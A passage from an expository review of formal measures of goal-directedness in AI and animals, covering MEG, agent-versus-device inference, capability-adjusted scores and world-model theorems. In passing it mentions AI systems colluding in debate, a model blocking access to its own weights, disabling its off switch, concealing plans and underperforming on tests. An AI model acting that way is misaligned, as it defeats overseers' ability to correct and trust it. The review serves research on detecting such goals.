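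The recommender example supports his claim. Nobody ran an experiment on it, but adding the mechanisms to the diagram exposed an ambiguity that had gone unnoticed in the earlier version. However, a hypothetical experiment can settle a disagreement only if both sides accept the same description of it. Two people who disagree about what the ant's policy is would be running different tests.

### Whether anyone has run the algorithm

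No published work appears to run the algorithm on a real system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes it as a theoretical algorithm that people cannot apply in practice. Jørgensen and colleagues build on the definition, but their examples are proofs and simulations. They leave several possible uses with groups of language-model agents for later research, such as checking whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other before a judge have begun to collude.

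*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes that a system is an agent and uses adaptation to measure how capable it is. It defines an agent as a function that gives a policy for every possible shift in the environment, and calls the agent robustly capable if all these policies are optimal. For example, if a system learns that the wind measurements it relies on have changed, it should stop repeating them and estimate the wind from its other instruments. A frozen policy fits this definition of an agent because it is a function that gives the same policy for every shift, and the rock that blocks a pipe would fit for the same reason.

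The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* does run code to search for agents, but it uses a different method, which looks for clusters of variables that interact with the rest of the world only through a boundary. This method also merges agents that most people would count separately. For example, it counts several solar panels that respond identically to the sun as one agent, which the post's author found counterintuitive at first but later thought made sense.

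Language-model agents may offer the best chance to test the method in practice. Kenton and colleagues expected it to be most practical where experiments are easy to run, as in software. Singh and colleagues have since built an automated system that alters software environments in ways that matter to an agent's strategy and checks that the task is still solvable. It produced 4,000 altered tasks for training and 345 for testing. Researchers running the 2022 algorithm would also have to vary what counts as success and include trials in which the agent knows that its commands have no effect. Because these models rarely do exactly the same thing twice, the researchers would need to decide in advance how large a difference in behaviour counts as a response.

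## Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

On Daniel Dennett's account, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. This account does not need a threshold for what counts as a response, which would draw a sharp line between agents and everything else. The intentional stance, as Dennett calls it, predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's make-up.

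*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Game-playing programs are at the other extreme. Part of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" describes it in a few words.

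### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. In their scheme, a "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation is a utility function, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action and sometimes makes a mistake. An observer who starts out thinking the two kinds of explanation equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

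P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations, and M_d is the same for the device explanations.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent had a balloon as its goal. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanations made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanations did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was a device was close to 1. The test still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

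On another path, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanations did better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanations did much better if agents could occasionally switch goals. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective.

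A general version of the method gives shorter explanations more weight. This can never strongly favour agent explanations, because a device explanation can include a program for planning and so need never be much longer than the corresponding agent explanation. Penalising slow programs as well would help, but the penalty would not count the planning in agent explanations, so everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving less weight to complicated goals.

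Kenton and colleagues found two faults in this approach. If a system makes only a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. And because the method uses only actual behaviour, it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three co-authors, keeps Dennett's idea but uses predictive accuracy instead of description length. It defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

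A utility function alone does not predict behaviour, because a system might pursue it well or badly. MEG therefore considers every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Choosing the most random policy avoids extra assumptions, such as that a mouse makes more mistakes when the cheese is on its left. From this set, which we can call Π_U, MEG selects the policy that best predicts the system's real behaviour and compares it with pure chance:

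MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy, the sum runs over its decisions D, Pa is the information available at each decision, and n_D is the number of options.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right, this time without any ice. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Among policies with the same expected utility, the most random one chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action), where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches always taking the best action. An expected utility of 0.6 requires β = ln 2, which gives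 a 0.8 probability of heading for the cheese.

The average log probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would average ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

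The same method works in Markov decision processes, where an algorithm adjusts β step by step, raising it if the system does better than the predicted policy and lowering it if the system does worse. If the system is neither optimal nor as bad as possible, the algorithm settles on the most random policy that does exactly as well as the system.

MEG can handle a single two-way choice, which was a problem for the earlier method. But its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. For example, ten choices between four options allow a score of up to 10 ln 4, or about 13.9. MacDermott and his co-authors interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random, and a longer task can provide more of it.

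### Scale, sign and influence

Doubling all of a system's utilities does not change its preferences, so it should not change the score. A simpler measure that fixed β at 1 and used the resulting policy to predict the mouse would fail this test. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the prediction would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem keener on the cheese only because the units had changed. For the 80% mouse, doubling would lower the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss. MEG avoids this because it chooses the β that fits best, and doubling the utilities just halves that β.

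The proof of this property also covers multiplying the utilities by a negative number, which reverses the goal. A policy that reliably minimises a utility function therefore scores as high as one that reliably maximises it. For example, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the most random way of always missing the cheese is to run away from it every time, and this predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and his co-authors defend this result by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and that consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. They add that the score could be made negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. Anyone using MEG to look for dangerous goals would need to check whether a system is maximising or minimising the utility function, because a system that always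 protects its off switch would get the same score as one that always disables it.

If a system cannot affect a utility, its score is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is to choose uniformly at random, which predicts no better than chance.

An observer often does not know what a system might be pursuing. MacDermott and his co-authors give the example of a recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, the observer chooses a set of possible utility functions, such as all those over certain target variables, and takes the highest MEG that any of them gives. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse may prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent, and the first two possibilities give the same score.

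In this version, if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate variable, its score for the intermediate variable must be at least as high as its score for the final outcome. The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the average final utility that follows from it, so the two utility functions rank all policies in the same way. MacDermott and his co-authors conclude that a system aiming at some outcome a week from now must also appear to be aiming at something tomorrow. This helps an observer who cannot wait a week, but MEG cannot show whether the system values tomorrow's outcome for its own sake or only as a means, a distinction the 2022 algorithm was designed to make.

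### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and his co-authors tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The agent gets 10 points for each step at the goal, loses 10 for each step on the cliff and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. The researchers calculated MEG for this reward function and also used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function over positions.

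"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on good policies made worse by replacing a share of their moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1.

The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 with four. More policies do well when the goal is wide, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it, although this does not explain the rise at the end. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it was aiming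 for those squares in particular.

These results also show that the measure is sensitive to random moves. A perfect policy scored 37.8 for the true reward, but one with 10% random moves scored only 2.4. A likely reason is that, under MEG, a goal-directed system should make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The search for a utility function is imperfect too. With a one-square goal it reached 34.3 on average, below the 37.8 for the true reward, and MacDermott and his co-authors warn that in general it gives only a lower bound.

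### Comparison with the 2022 definition

An appendix to "Measuring Goal-Directedness" compares maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with the definition of an agent by Kenton and colleagues. MEG does not require anyone to label variables as mechanisms. It also treats a utility as a hypothesis about the system's state of mind, whereas Kenton and colleagues' 2022 algorithm looks for the utility among the variables already in the model. MEG gives a degree instead of a yes or no. Calculating it requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, which is feasible at least for small problems but may be impractical for large ones.

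The main drawback that MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge is that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

The score of the rock in the pipe depends on whether we observe pipes of one width or several. Suppose the rock could have been small, medium or large, only a medium one would block the pipe, and the rock is medium. If we treat its size as a decision and a blocked pipe as the goal, the rock follows the only optimal policy and gets the maximum score, ln 3 or about 1.10. MEG therefore has the same flaw that Kenton and colleagues found in the earlier method. If we observe pipes of three equally common widths, each needing a rock of a different size, the same rock blocks a third of them. A rock of random size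 would do just as well, so the score falls to zero.

MacDermott and his co-authors suggest a remedy of this kind, measuring MEG while experimenters intervene on the environment, but leave it for future work. The change would bring the measure closer to the 2022 definition.

### Whether MEG answers Shah

MEG easily handles the constant utility function that Shah assigned to a system acting at random. Every system scores zero for it, because no action can change a constant. Jørgensen and colleagues write that, under their own definition of agency, describing something as an agent with a constant utility makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. Shah's twitching robot also scores zero for every utility function if its movements are uniformly random, because nothing predicts such movements better than chance.

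Shah's other construction, which awards a point for whatever the system does, still works, because a deterministic system is uniquely optimal for it and gets the maximum score. MacDermott and his co-authors accept this and avoid the problem by measuring goal-directedness with respect to variables that do not include the system's own actions.

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time, just like a mouse that tosses a coin, so its score for the cheese is zero. Its score for its own position is 0.69. Restricting goals to the cheese therefore excludes a goal that Shah's construction would have allowed. But the modeller has to decide that the cheese is a possible goal and that the position is only a record of the action. This can be difficult, because the state of the world often contains traces of everything a system has done. A language model's action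 is the text it produces, and MacDermott and his co-authors say that measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would not be very insightful.

They mention that one could penalise complex utility functions instead, which is closer to what Fernandez proposed in reply to Shah. Abel and colleagues describe both simplicity and maximum entropy as principles that an observer adds to rule out uninteresting goals. Shah's result still holds if the utility function can be anything. MEG instead measures how well some utility function over chosen variables predicts a system, which may be not at all.

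### The objections of Rajcic and Søgaard

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They test MEG on variations of the mouse example, with more worrying cases in mind, such as a language model that tries to block people's access to its weights.

In one variation, there is no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese, and the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But under the formula, a utility that no action can change always scores zero, which means the agent is not goal-directed towards it. They acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the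 cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but that is because none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

A better objection is that a mouse can want cheese very much and still score low because it rarely finds any. Suppose it always heads for the cheese when there is some, moves at random when there is none, and finds cheese on one trial in ten. Its score is 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07, although it wants cheese as much as a mouse that scores 0.69. MacDermott et al. say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, which is a good reason not to read a low score as a sign of safety.

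Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the mouse's goal-directedness score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict may depend on how one models the choice. MacDermott and his co-authors state their theorem about influence only for models whose graph has no path from the decision to the utility, and a modeller might well draw a path here. But their proof relies only on the policies having equal expected utility, so the score is zero with or without the path.

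The objection about the granularity of goals is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Suppose half the trials offer cheddar on one side and nothing on the other, and half offer cheddar on one side and an olive on the other. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheddar but only 0.35 for the goal of getting any food, which doesn't predict which side the mouse will choose when both have food. MEG can therefore distinguish the two goals if some trials lead them to different predictions and the model includes the difference between the foods. With only the first kind of trial, the scores would be identical.

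The formula does not determine which differences to record. When the utility is unknown, recording more of them never lowers the score, because any utility function over "food or nothing" is also one over "cheddar, olive or nothing". So without a penalty for complexity, the measure tends to favour very specific goals, as it did in CliffWorld, where the policy's goal seemed to involve only the nearest squares. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer's choices affect the answer here.

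In their last variation, two mice see each other's decisions and move at the same time. This creates a loop in the causal graph, and they argue that calculating what each mouse should do, given what the other will do, quickly becomes impractical. However, an observer who knows how the second mouse behaves can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate the score as usual. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, there is no loop. The harder problem is that the second mouse may react. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing to mislead its rival, and a model that leaves out the rival's reaction would count the bluff as a mistake.

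Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and a model of it, not a property of the system alone. Dennett's followers could accept much of this, since they ascribe goals because doing so is useful for prediction. In reply to the same worry, *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated objectives. Two observers who disagree about which variables to use can still agree on the score for each choice. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, though they do not reject such measures altogether.

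### Separating effort from ability

A mouse may miss the cheese 20% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell or because it does not care much. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this kind mix goal-directedness with capability. (Shah is one of the paper's authors.) They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

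GD = (R − R_0) / (R_c − R_0),

where R is the system's average reward, R_0 is the reward from acting at random, and R_c is the reward that the system would get if it made full use of its capabilities. If the 80% mouse can smell the cheese correctly only 80% of the time, it is doing its best and scores 1. If it could find the cheese every time, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes a different separation. Its "intention quotient" places a policy on a scale from 0, for the policy least likely to reach a goal, to 1 for the policy most likely to. "Agency" is the gap between the chances of success under those two policies. If the gap is small, there is too little evidence to call the behaviour intentional. The three measures treat the same mice quite differently, assuming that every mouse could find the cheese each time:

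| Mouse's behaviour | MEG | GD | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads for it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | −1 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues estimated R_c for language models by splitting tasks into parts and testing each part on its own. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only job. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build with errors of that size, and compared that height with the heights of the towers it actually built.

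Most of the eight models, all available by early 2025, did not fully use their abilities. They took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something general about each model.

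The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. For example, a model may have stopped measuring because training taught it to keep its answers short. A low score would then show that it was pursuing a different goal, not that it lacked one.

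Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead measured how consistent a model's errors are. They ran models many times on the same questions and divided the error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0. In the tasks and models they tested, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

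That inference goes beyond the measurements. A model with no unwanted goal may give the same wrong answer every time because it has a fact wrong. A system could also give varying answers while pursuing one goal by different means.

Measures for governance have also begun to appear. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophy. It scores purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and uses the resulting levels as thresholds for managing risk. Systems that only react and have no representation of a goal get the lowest level of purpose. AlphaGo's move-chooser also only reacts, yet Orseau and colleagues thought such a system could strongly invite the intentional stance.

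### Looking for goals inside a system

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the second method to its probability under the first. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states and so favour policies that plan ahead. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy, rather than calculating the ratio directly.

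In small decision problems with ten states, policies with a goal stayed in the same state less often, and this was the most useful clue for identifying them. Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on feedback about one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text and others on feedback about every token. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart from their internal activity, and it could still do so when the models had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. The two kinds of training therefore affect internal activity differently, but it is much less clear that feedback on one random token makes a model more goal-directed.

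Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can find goals, because different systems may implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activity rather than weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the failure may be due to their choice of classifier.

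Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in mazes it could see in full. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, but adding a key that opened nothing did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

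The researchers then trained a classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the model and its goal roughly where they were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

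The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move would have fitted the map, since two of the four possible moves can be equally good in an open maze. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did, as 87% of moves on average were right in the maze and 82.5% were right on the map. The model's choices did not change when the researchers altered its activity in a single layer at the positions they had used to read the maps. They say that showing a causal link between the maps and the moves remains an open problem.

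## What adaptive behaviour implies about an agent's internal model

The blurred maze maps came from a single language model, GPT-OSS-20B. Forum writers had been arguing more generally about whether every system that behaves like a planner must contain a model of its surroundings. Some followed Dennett in judging a system by its behaviour alone. Others cared about internal workings because many arguments about dangerous AI refer to them, for instance by describing systems that conceal their plans. The standard difficult case is a lookup table that pairs every possible sequence of observations with an action. A large enough table could act exactly as a planner would without doing any planning.

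### The agent structure problem

According to *Agent structure problem*, a short page on the question's history, Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (John Wentworth, 2022) explains a more specific claim, for which Thomas Kwa had offered a prize. The claim is that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very probably has an internal world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or better at steering.

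Wentworth wanted the search process and the world model to be separate parts of the system. The search process takes a problem or goal as input, outputs a plan, and doesn't otherwise interact with the rest of the system. The world model is a data structure that other parts can consult. He said a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts "gets no credit". He also wouldn't accept a proof that works only in Markov decision processes, because they lack the hidden state found in everyday life.

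Alex Altair came closest to a mathematical statement. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, supposes that some function, struct, scores each policy from 0 (no agent structure) to 1 (an ideal agent). He would like to find a function ε such that

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for every policy π that has run for t steps, falls short of ideal performance by at most δ, and has a description no longer than n. The result would be interesting if ε fell towards zero as the run grew longer and the shortfall smaller. The limit on length excludes lookup tables. With one yes-or-no observation per step, a table needs 2^t rows, which is over a million after 20 steps. The environments must also be varied, since a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops. Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, because he has not defined struct or the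 measure of performance.

Another reply to the lookup table example is that only a planner could have written the table, so the planning happened earlier. Kenton and colleagues reasoned the same way when they counted a thermostat and its designers as one agent. This reply preserves the claim, but it doesn't explain what is inside the table.

Alex Flint raised a different difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's post. He described a program that starts with a plan, then repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts the plan to suit them. It never stores a best guess about the world, yet in the long run it should reach the same plan as a program with a separate model and planner. So the best-performing agents need not have a separate model and planner. Flint's program would generally need more computation, and he suggested trying to prove that the most efficient agents do have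 this separation. Altair's limit on length would not rule out Flint's program, because a slow program can be short.

### The good regulator theorem

A much older paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), claimed to prove that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. But it defined success as making the outcome as predictable as possible, so a thermostat that reliably keeps a room far too hot counts as good, as Alfred Harwood points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Alex Turner, another forum researcher, gives the example of streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome certain, so it counts as a good regulator with a model of the streets.

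The proof shows only that the simplest successful regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, in which case the regulator would hardly count as a model of the system.

Wentworth had tried to repair the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by splitting the regulator's information in two. The regulator first sees some data and keeps a summary. It later receives a second input, which in effect chooses the task, and must act on only the summary and that input. For example, a mouse might see a larder once and only later learn which food to fetch. It need only remember where the cheese is if the task is always to fetch cheese, but it must remember where every food is if it could have to fetch any of them. In general, if every difference in what the data imply about the system would affect the best action for some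 task, an optimal summary must contain all the information the data provide about the system. The smallest such summary contains only that information.

This is a much better argument that flexible behaviour requires information about the world. But it assumes that the regulator has a separate memory, and Wentworth called it a side project. He was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure as well as its outward behaviour.

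Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what it means. For them, a regulator is good if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within acceptable states forever. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently with what the regulator senses. The beliefs may be trivial, and two observers may attribute different ones to the same system. The theorem applies even to simple robots that seem to have no model, so meeting its conditions does not show that a system is sophisticated.

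### Adapting to changes in the environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) require more of the system and so can conclude more about it. They use a causal influence diagram with one decision, and that decision must not affect any environment variable that influences utility. Image classification is a typical example. The observer knows the utility function and the set of variables, but not how the variables affect one another. The best policy must depend on the state of the environment.

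Richens and Everitt call an intervention local if it changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value. Suppose the agent knows what the change is and chooses an optimal policy after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. They prove that, for almost all such diagrams, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility, including variables the agent never observes.

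A variation on the mouse example, with invented numbers, shows how the proof works. The floor is dry, so the mouse always reaches the square it chooses, and it gets a reward of 1 if the cheese is there. It cannot see or smell the cheese before choosing. When the cook is at home, the cheese is on the right with probability p = 0.8. The observer wants to find p but can only watch which way the mouse goes.

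If the experimenter keeps the cook at home, the mouse goes right, which shows only that p is above one half. The experimenter therefore mixes two interventions. With probability q the cook stays at home and the cheese goes wherever it usually would, and otherwise the experimenter puts the cheese on the left. The mouse knows q but not which of the two has happened. Its advantage from going right is

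q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

The agent should go left when q is below 1/(2p) and right when q is above it. If the observer sees the choice switch at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

Next, the experimenter sends the cook out and repeats the method, this time mixing in placing the cheese on the right. Suppose this shows that the cheese is now on the right with probability 0.4. Since sending the cook out changed the odds, the cook's presence must affect where the cheese is. Finally, the experimenter leaves the cook alone. If the cheese is then on the right with probability 0.6, the cook must be at home half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The general proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time.

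The observer can still estimate p if the agent is imperfect. If the mouse's regret (the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy) can be as high as 0.05, its choice can flip anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt simulated the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. They also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies for any utility function.

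The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how spread out the outcomes are but not their average. The theorem's main weakness is that it requires the agent to cope with every possible intervention on every variable, which no real system does. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model. To simplify the proofs, they also left out decisions that affect the environment, so the theorem does not cover the mouse on the icy floor or most reinforcement learning. They expect the result to extend to such decisions.

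The 2022 definition of an agent requires only that the policy change, while the 2024 theorem requires the new policy to be nearly optimal every time. A mouse that switches sides at badly chosen points could satisfy the definition while knowing very little about the cook.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities do not change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

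The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem concerns each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

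The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. On the icy floor, a mouse that sets off to the right from the middle square lands on the right with probability 0.75. Suppose it must make ten tries and can walk back after each one. It chooses a bet with its opening move, which does not count as a try. If it opens to the left, it achieves the goal by succeeding at most r times, and if it opens to the right, it must succeed more than r times. With r = 7, the probability of more than seven successes is 0.53, so the mouse opens to the right. With r = 8, the probability of at most eight successes is 0.76, so it opens to the left. An optimal mouse would switch between r = 7 and r = 8 only if P were between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 tries, the range would narrow to about 0.744 to 0.754.

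Each try involves two sub-goals, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. At that depth the formula limits the error to 0.043 for an optimal agent and 0.061 for an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit for an optimal agent is 0.003, three times the probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare accidents.

An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need to know the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about them from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. Having to weigh up long sequences of steps forces an agent to know how likely each step is.

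The experiments tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. The method may therefore work in practice on agents that succeed only on average, but a 20-state world is much simpler than those in which language-model agents work.

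*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random and need not see the state, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its opening move would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough if the agent is deterministic. The mouse on the ice would choose four successes in a row over a single failure, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 is more than 0.25, but would prefer the single failure to five successes. These two choices imply that P is between 0.72 and 0.76.

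The extended theorem applies even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that an optimal agent can achieve these goals by moving mostly at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually reach the right state. It only has to reason about the opening bet. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

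### What "contains a model" means

In both theorems by Richens and his co-authors, a system contains a model if its policy determines the model, meaning that someone who could test the policy for long enough could work out the model. The mouse making ten tries might store only the rule "open to the left if r is 8 or more". The 8 carries information about the ice, but no part of the mouse has to represent the ice or simulate a slip. A lookup table that met either theorem's conditions would contain a model in the same sense, so the theorems do not rule out the table that started the dispute.

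The theorems do not show that the system plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about how the system uses the model. The theorems also do not show whether the system stores a goal, since the 2025 agent receives its goal as an input and the 2024 proof takes the utility function as known. They would earn no credit by Wentworth's standard, because they concern behaviour and because the 2025 environment has no hidden state, a kind of environment he had ruled out.

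These results still establish more than the theorems that derive beliefs and utilities from consistent choices. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random, which requires no knowledge of the world. Their method recovers the environment's real probabilities. Training a system to pursue long and varied goals is therefore at least as hard as learning how its environment works, whatever the system's internal structure.

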